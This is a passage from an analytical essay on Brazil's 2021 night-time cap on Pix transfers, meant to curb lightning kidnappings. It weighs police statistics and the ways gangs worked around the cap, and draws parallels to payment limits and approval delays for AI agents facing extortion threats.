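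Finextra's *Brazilian kidnappers take advantage of new PIX payments system* reported a 40 per cent rise in lightning kidnappings in São Paulo in the first half of 2021, which police attributed to Pix. The central bank announced its response that August, and Máximo, a reporter for the state news agency, gave the rise in kidnappings and robberies as the reason. The main rules took effect on 4 October:

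- Individuals could transfer no more than 1,000 reais (about 190 dollars) between 8 pm and 6 am, when most of the attacks happened. The limit covered Pix, older bank transfers and debit cards.
- A request to raise a limit took effect only after 24 to 48 hours, although a customer could lower a limit at once. According to The Rio Times, some banks had been granting increases instantly.
- Customers could register payees in advance to receive larger sums, but a new registration also took at least 24 hours.
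- Companies were exempt.

João Manoel Pinho de Mello, a director of the central bank, argued that the cap would discourage lightning kidnapping because criminals might get only 1,000 reais. He also said that nine in ten Pix transfers at those hours were for 500 reais or less, so few customers would notice the change. The owner of an AI agent could likewise set its cap a little above what the agent normally spends.

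The Brazilian cap meets the three conditions for a commitment better than the agent wallets described earlier. The bank enforces it, the customer can't raise it before morning, and a kidnapper can learn about it from the news. It is also compulsory, like Schelling's secret ballot. A customer can't waive the 24-hour wait in advance, so a kidnapper has no waiver to demand. But the limit applied separately at each institution, so someone with accounts at three banks could presumably send 3,000 reais in a night.

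### What the police counts show

No clean before-and-after measure of the cap's effect exists. The rules started everywhere in Brazil on the same day, so there is no region without them to compare, and the police statistics are poor. João Henrique Martins, who coordinated a command centre for São Paulo's security agencies, told a state assembly inquiry that the civil police, the military police and the banks each had their own figures, and that none of them matched (Alesp, *Comissão Parlamentar de Inquérito Golpes com Pix e Clonagem de Cartões*, 2023). Police could record the same event as robbery, extortion or kidnapping for extortion.

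Several partial counts exist. Gazeta's *Criminosos transformam vítimas de sequestro em laranjas para fazer transferências de Pix* (2022) gives figures for the city of São Paulo from its anti-kidnapping police. The Rio Times' *Kidnappings in Sao Paulo state reach the highest level in 15 years* (2023) reports the newspaper O Estadão's count for the whole state. ABCD Jornal's *Registros do ‘golpe do amor’ passaram de 58 casos, em 2022* (2024) gives the anti-kidnapping police's count of cases in which a gang lured the victim through a dating app. For Espírito Santo, a smaller state, Gazeta's *Em 2 meses, Grande Vitória tem 9 casos de sequestro-relâmpago* (2022) gives official figures for robberies in which the robbers held the victim.

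| What the count covers | Earlier figure | Later figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning kidnappings, São Paulo city | 30 in 2019, 42 in 2021 | 4 in early 2022 | A Gazeta |
| Victims held for at least a day, São Paulo city | 5 in 2019, 13 in 2021 | 3 in the first quarter of 2022 | A Gazeta |
| Kidnappings, São Paulo state | 160 in 2021 | 165 from January to September 2022 | The Rio Times |
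| Dating-app kidnappings, São Paulo | 58 in the first half of 2022 | 25 in the first half of 2023, 2 in the first half of 2024 | ABCD Jornal |
| Robberies in which the victim was held, Espírito Santo | 162 in 2021 | 154 from January to November 2022 | A Gazeta |

The evidence for the rise in kidnappings that prompted the cap is weaker than the percentage suggests. In the city's figures, the 40 per cent increase amounts to 12 more cases in 2021 than in 2019. If kidnappings happened independently and at a steady rate, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Finextra's 40 per cent figure covers a different period, the first half of 2021.

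The best sign that the cap worked is the drop to four lightning kidnappings in early 2022, a pace of about 16 a year and less than half the 2021 total. But the same police division counted 58 dating-app kidnappings in the first half of 2022. Either the crime surged later in those six months, or the police were recording similar cases in another category.

Other figures show that kidnappings increased in 2022, the cap's first full year. Rocha, Passos and colleagues (2023), in *Sou da Paz Analisa Panorama 2022*, a review of São Paulo's official crime statistics, found that kidnapping for extortion rose by 143.5 per cent that year, more than any other violent crime. They suggest that Pix kidnappings may be one of the main reasons. O Estadão's count implies a smaller rise of 38 per cent, to about 220 kidnappings in the state, if they continued at the same rate in the last three months of the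 year as in the first nine.

Neither figure proves that the cap failed. Robberies in the state also rose by 10.7 per cent that year, and vehicle robberies by 23 per cent, as life returned to normal after the pandemic. Without the cap, kidnappings might have risen even more. Still, it seems clear that limiting night transfers to 1,000 reais was not enough to stop kidnappings from increasing.

Dating-app kidnappings then almost disappeared, but the cap probably wasn't the cause, because it was already in force when they peaked. The police credit their own work, saying they persuaded dating companies to cooperate, arrested gang leaders, and then went after the people who received the money. They also arrested 25 women who had lured victims. Courts handed out sentences of 30 to 40 years. The police have an interest in this account, but arrests by their anti-kidnapping division did rise, from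 138 in 2021 to 303 in 2022, according to The Rio Times. Meanwhile, the central bank relaxed some of its limits. For example, Nunes reports that it raised the maximum cash withdrawal through Pix at night from 100 reais to 1,000.

It is uncertain whether Pix increased robbery in general. Dellabarba's (2023) master's dissertation, *Tecnologia de Pagamento Instantâneo*, examined thefts and robberies of mobile phones in the state of Rio de Janeiro. The first two methods compared places whose crime rates had already been moving differently before Pix, so they could not isolate its effect. The third used a comparison group built to follow the same earlier trend, and gave no evidence that Pix had increased phone theft or robbery. Changes in these crimes seemed to have more to do with pandemic restrictions on movement. The dissertation did not study kidnapping or test the cap, but it is a reason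 to doubt that a limit on Pix would reduce street crime much.

### Waiting for the limit to reset

On the day the cap took effect, Fernando Capez, the head of São Paulo's consumer protection agency, warned that it could have a "contrary effect" and make kidnappings longer. Câmara Municipal de São Paulo's *Justificativa* (2022), the explanatory note to a city councillor's bill, quotes the warning. The councillor thought the cap was cosmetic and wanted to ban Pix for accounts at the city's bank branches.

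Capez's worry makes sense because the night limit ends at 6 am. Suppose a gang seizes a woman at 11 pm, and her bank lets her send 10,000 reais during the day. The gang can take 1,000 reais at once or hold her for seven more hours and collect at least another 9,000. Waiting is worthwhile if each hour costs them less than about 1,290 reais in effort and risk. If her daytime limit were also 1,000 reais, they would have to make her request an increase and wait at least 24 hours for it. If each hour costs them 500 reais, waiting until morning would cost 3,500 reais, and waiting for the increase would cost at least 12,000.

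The raise delay is therefore a much stronger barrier than the night cap, provided the daytime limit is low too. A gang can also avoid the night cap by starting earlier. In Vitória, the capital of Espírito Santo, a robber made a pregnant woman send 3,000 reais to three people in about 20 minutes, according to Gazeta. A Gazeta's *Como sair da mira de bandidos que fazem sequestros* places what seems to be the same attack in the afternoon, when the night cap did not apply. No published count breaks kidnappings down by hour, so it is unknown whether many gangs changed their schedules.

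Kidnappers in Espírito Santo held one man for about 36 hours without food or water while they made him send money through Pix and withdraw cash. That is long enough to outlast both the night cap and a 24-hour wait, but A Gazeta doesn't mention whether the kidnappers were waiting for either to end.

The prosecutor Marcelo Barone told the state assembly in November 2023 that he had been getting as many as two cases a week in which a gang held someone captive, which he had not seen since 2001. He blamed Pix itself, not the limit on it (Alesp, *CPI*, 2023). Longer kidnappings seem to have been becoming more common before the cap could have had much effect. The city's police figures show 5 people held for at least a day in 2019 and 13 in 2021, and the cap was in force for only the last three months of 2021. Capez may have been right that the cap lengthened some kidnappings, but nobody has shown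 that it did so in general.

The central bank's rules allowed banks to block a suspicious Pix transfer, once sent, for up to 72 hours. Capez also argued in F3 Notícias that this would reduce scams but would not solve lightning kidnapping. Unlike a fraudster, a kidnapper whose payment is blocked still has the victim and may keep her until the money arrives.

### Finding more money than the limit allowed

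A cap on transfers does not limit how much a victim can borrow. Barone described two workers who went to buy a car and were trapped by a gang, which forced them to take out loans and send money through Pix. When the bank's manager phoned to check, she spoke to one of the criminals and approved the loan. In another case, the captors took the kind of photograph banks ask new customers for, used it to open an account in the victim's name, borrowed through that account, and moved the money on through a second one.

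Police in São Paulo described the same method in 2022. They thought the main purpose of the new accounts was to make the money harder to trace, since gangs also used them to receive payments from later victims. Using accounts in previous victims' names also saved the gangs the 500 or 600 reais that, according to Barone, people charged to lend them a bank account. That fee would take at least half of a single night transfer of 1,000 reais.

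An AI agent with a 50 dollar payment cap could have the same weakness if it can apply for credit or open accounts. Unless the design firm's owner forbids both, a threatener could demand a loan agreement instead of money.

Some people tried to protect themselves by leaving the phone with their banking apps at home, so they couldn't pay anyone on the street. Barone knew of cases in which the criminals then took the victim to the house, which turned the crime into a more serious robbery. Leaving the phone at home resembles restricting an agent's permissions. The victim couldn't pay on the spot but could still lead the criminals to the phone.

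Other gangs demanded money from the victim's family. In March 2023 kidnappers near São Paulo seized an estate agent who had gone to meet a date and demanded 20,000 to 30,000 reais from his wife, according to ABCD Jornal's *Foram cumpridos 26 mandados de busca e apreensão* (2023). J1 Diário's *Polícia desmantela quadrilha especializada em sequestro e roubo de caminhoneiros em SP* describes a gang that held a lorry driver for 24 hours and asked his relatives for 30,000 reais. Neither report mentions the cap, and kidnappers were demanding ransoms from families long before Pix existed, so these cases don't establish that the cap led kidnappers to turn from victims to people with more money.

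Requiring a second person's approval would not necessarily have helped. One reader of Finextra's report recommended software that makes a second account holder approve each payment, but another pointed out that captors would force the captive to phone that person, probably a spouse or friend, who would release the money. If an AI agent needs its owner's approval to pay, the owner is in the same position as that spouse or friend.

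The cap did at least limit some losses. Érico Mangaravite, a police chief in Vitória, advised people to lower their limits to what they normally spend and to plan a day ahead for larger payments. He thought a victim with a low limit would lose much less money, though he didn't claim that the limit would keep kidnappers away.

### Cash boxes, tills and safes

Limits on cash are older than limits on Pix. The Gazeta editorial *Sequestros com Pix* says lightning kidnappings spread in Brazil in the 1990s and 2000s along with cash machines. It says withdrawal limits, restricted hours and cameras discouraged the criminals, but it gives no figures and doesn't separate the effect of the limits from that of the cameras.

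Bus drivers in the United States used to carry change, which made them attractive to robbers. At the end of the 1960s, New York and other cities began to require the exact fare, which passengers dropped into a locked box that the driver couldn't open. Robberies of drivers fell sharply. The rule worked much like a payment cap of zero that anyone, including a robber, could see by taking the bus.

Whether the robbers moved elsewhere is less clear. Subway robberies in New York increased in the same period, but they had been rising for several years, and crime was increasing across the city. The increase could reflect displacement, but it could also mean the subway was becoming more dangerous for other reasons.

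Convenience stores adopted a weaker limit. Staff kept a small sum in the till, dropped the rest into a safe they couldn't open, and put up signs saying so. In the 1970s, a group of 7-Eleven stores in southern California tried this and had fewer robberies than similar stores that did not. This comparison is better evidence than a before-and-after count, but the stores also cleared their windows, improved the lighting and trained their staff, so the cash limit may explain only part of the difference.

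Pharmacies have used delays against robbers who want opioid painkillers. In 2015 the American chain CVS put time-delay safes in its Indianapolis pharmacies, with signs warning that staff could not open them at once. CVS later reported that robberies there had fallen by 70 per cent, but it gave no comparison group. It had chosen Indianapolis because the city had unusually many pharmacy robberies, and such peaks often decline without any intervention.

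The trials don't show how much the signs matter, because the stores and pharmacies introduced them together with the safes. A robber who sees a sign on the door has not yet threatened anyone and can leave without losing anything. But someone who writes to an AI agent to threaten it has usually done so before learning that the agent has a limit, unless he has read about it elsewhere.

Waiting is risky for a shop robber, as for the street robber in the earlier example. In Brazil, a delay also gave relatives time to notice that someone had not come home. Martins told the assembly that some rescues began this way and others when a relative saw strange payments from a joint account. Police still had to find the victim, and Barone complained that the central bank, citing customers' privacy, refused to make banks record the location of Pix payments.

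### Do criminals move to fraud, or to the people with the keys?

Brazil's crime figures are consistent with a move from robbery to fraud. Gazeta's *Brasileiros sofreram 258 golpes por hora em 2025; crime quintuplicou desde 2018* (2026) reports that robberies fell 18.3 per cent in 2025, from about 745,000 to 611,000, while recorded fraud rose 3.1 per cent to 2.2 million cases. Paulino's *Roubos em São Paulo caem ao menor nível em 26 anos* (2026) reports the São Paulo state government's claim that robberies in the state had fallen to their lowest level in 26 years.

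Walter Faria, a director of the Brazilian banking federation, told the state assembly that criminals who used to blow up cash machines had moved to digital crime, where they don't risk their lives. This is plausible, but he offered no evidence that the same people had changed crimes. He was also defending the safety of the banks' apps, which gave him a reason to blame criminals' ingenuity. Recorded fraud was already growing before the cap on Pix and rose more than fivefold between 2018 and 2025. To show that the limits pushed anyone from robbery to fraud, a study would have to follow individual offenders, or compare areas where robbery became harder with areas where it didn't.

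Fraud matters to the owner of an AI agent even if no robber has ever switched from robbery to fraud. An agent that can't pay more than 50 dollars to someone who makes threats may still recommend that its owner pay a false invoice, and she may pay it without realising anyone has tried to harm her.

In a more violent form of displacement, criminals would turn from protected money to the people who can unlock it. Bank robbers have often used hostages for this purpose. In December 2004 a gang got past the locks and alarms of the Northern Bank in Belfast by holding the families of two bank officials hostage. The gang made the men go to work as usual and help remove about 26 million pounds from the vault.

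Security specialists often explain such kidnappings as a response to better vaults. The Belfast robbery shows that a strong vault doesn't protect the people with access to it, but one case can't show that better vaults make kidnappings more common. Testing that would require comparing the number of attacks on staff at banks that strengthened their vaults with the number at similar banks that did not. Requiring two keyholders didn't protect the Northern Bank either, because the gang took two families hostage.

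Holders of cryptocurrency have a similar problem. A well-designed wallet is very hard to break into remotely, but its owner can transfer everything in a few minutes, and nobody can reverse the payment. In January 2025 kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of Ledger, which makes devices that protect cryptocurrency from hackers. They cut off one of his fingers and demanded a ransom from another co-founder before police freed him. The attack fits the idea that better protection for money leads criminals to threaten people instead, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the kidnappers knew he was rich. Attacks on other holders have drawn attention too, but cryptocurrency has risen in value and more people are known to own it, and either change would produce more attacks even if wallets were no safer than before.

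The firm's owner has more reason to worry about a threatening email than about a kidnapping. Few criminals would plan a kidnapping to get $5,000 from a small business, and they can send an email from home. The bank and cryptocurrency cases matter more to a company whose agents handle large sums. If one employee can lift the limits on an agent that controls $10 million, the limits make that employee worth threatening in person. The company can reduce this risk by using the scattered approvers and fixed delays described earlier and by keeping the approvers' names private.

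### What carries over to AI agents

A kidnapping needs people to find the victim, drive the car and guard her, and each of them risks a long prison sentence. If all this costs a gang the equivalent of 2,000 reais, a reliable cap of 1,000 makes the crime unprofitable even if every victim pays. The same cap would not discourage someone who can send threats to AI agents for a few cents each, as the earlier payoff calculation showed. The Brazilian results are uncertain, but they suggest that criminals may keep committing even an expensive crime under a cap if they can get more by waiting or by forcing the victim to borrow.

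Police can also break up a gang that works in one city. The dating-app kidnappings needed guards, leaders, people to receive the money and women to contact the victims, and police arrested people in several of these roles. Someone in another country who threatens AI agents needs far less help. A kidnapper has to catch the same person again to rob her twice, but an extortionist can threaten the same agent again the next day, when its cap has reset.

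Brazil's delay on limit increases would be easy to copy. If Circle made every owner of an agent wallet wait 24 hours for an increase instead of a few minutes, a threatener who knew the product would know that no agent using it could exceed its cap that evening, even if the owner wanted it to. He wouldn't have to check each owner's settings or believe the agent's claims. Circle would also have to refuse exceptions, because an owner under threat would be the first to ask for one.

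Brazil's central bank also made banks use a shared directory to flag accounts that showed signs of fraud. A wallet company could refuse payments to flagged accounts, which would make threats more expensive by forcing the threatener to keep finding new accounts. This would work better for bank transfers than for cryptocurrency, because anyone can create a new cryptocurrency address for free, whereas a gang in São Paulo had to pay 500 reais to borrow a bank account.

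Banks in São Paulo also watch for transfers of unusual size or at unusual times, and can alert the police. An agent's wallet could report an attempt to pay a stranger more than the cap. If the report went to the wallet company's security staff, it wouldn't pass the threat on to the owner the way an approval request does. The staff could check whether other customers had received the same demand and block the payee for all of them.

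A cap on an agent doesn't limit the owner's own money. This is its main difference from Brazil's cap, which applied to the person in the kidnappers' car, who would have paid almost anything to get out. If the design firm were in São Paulo, the night limit would restrict the owner's personal transfers but not the company's, since companies were exempt. The threatener could also avoid the limit by demanding the money at noon.
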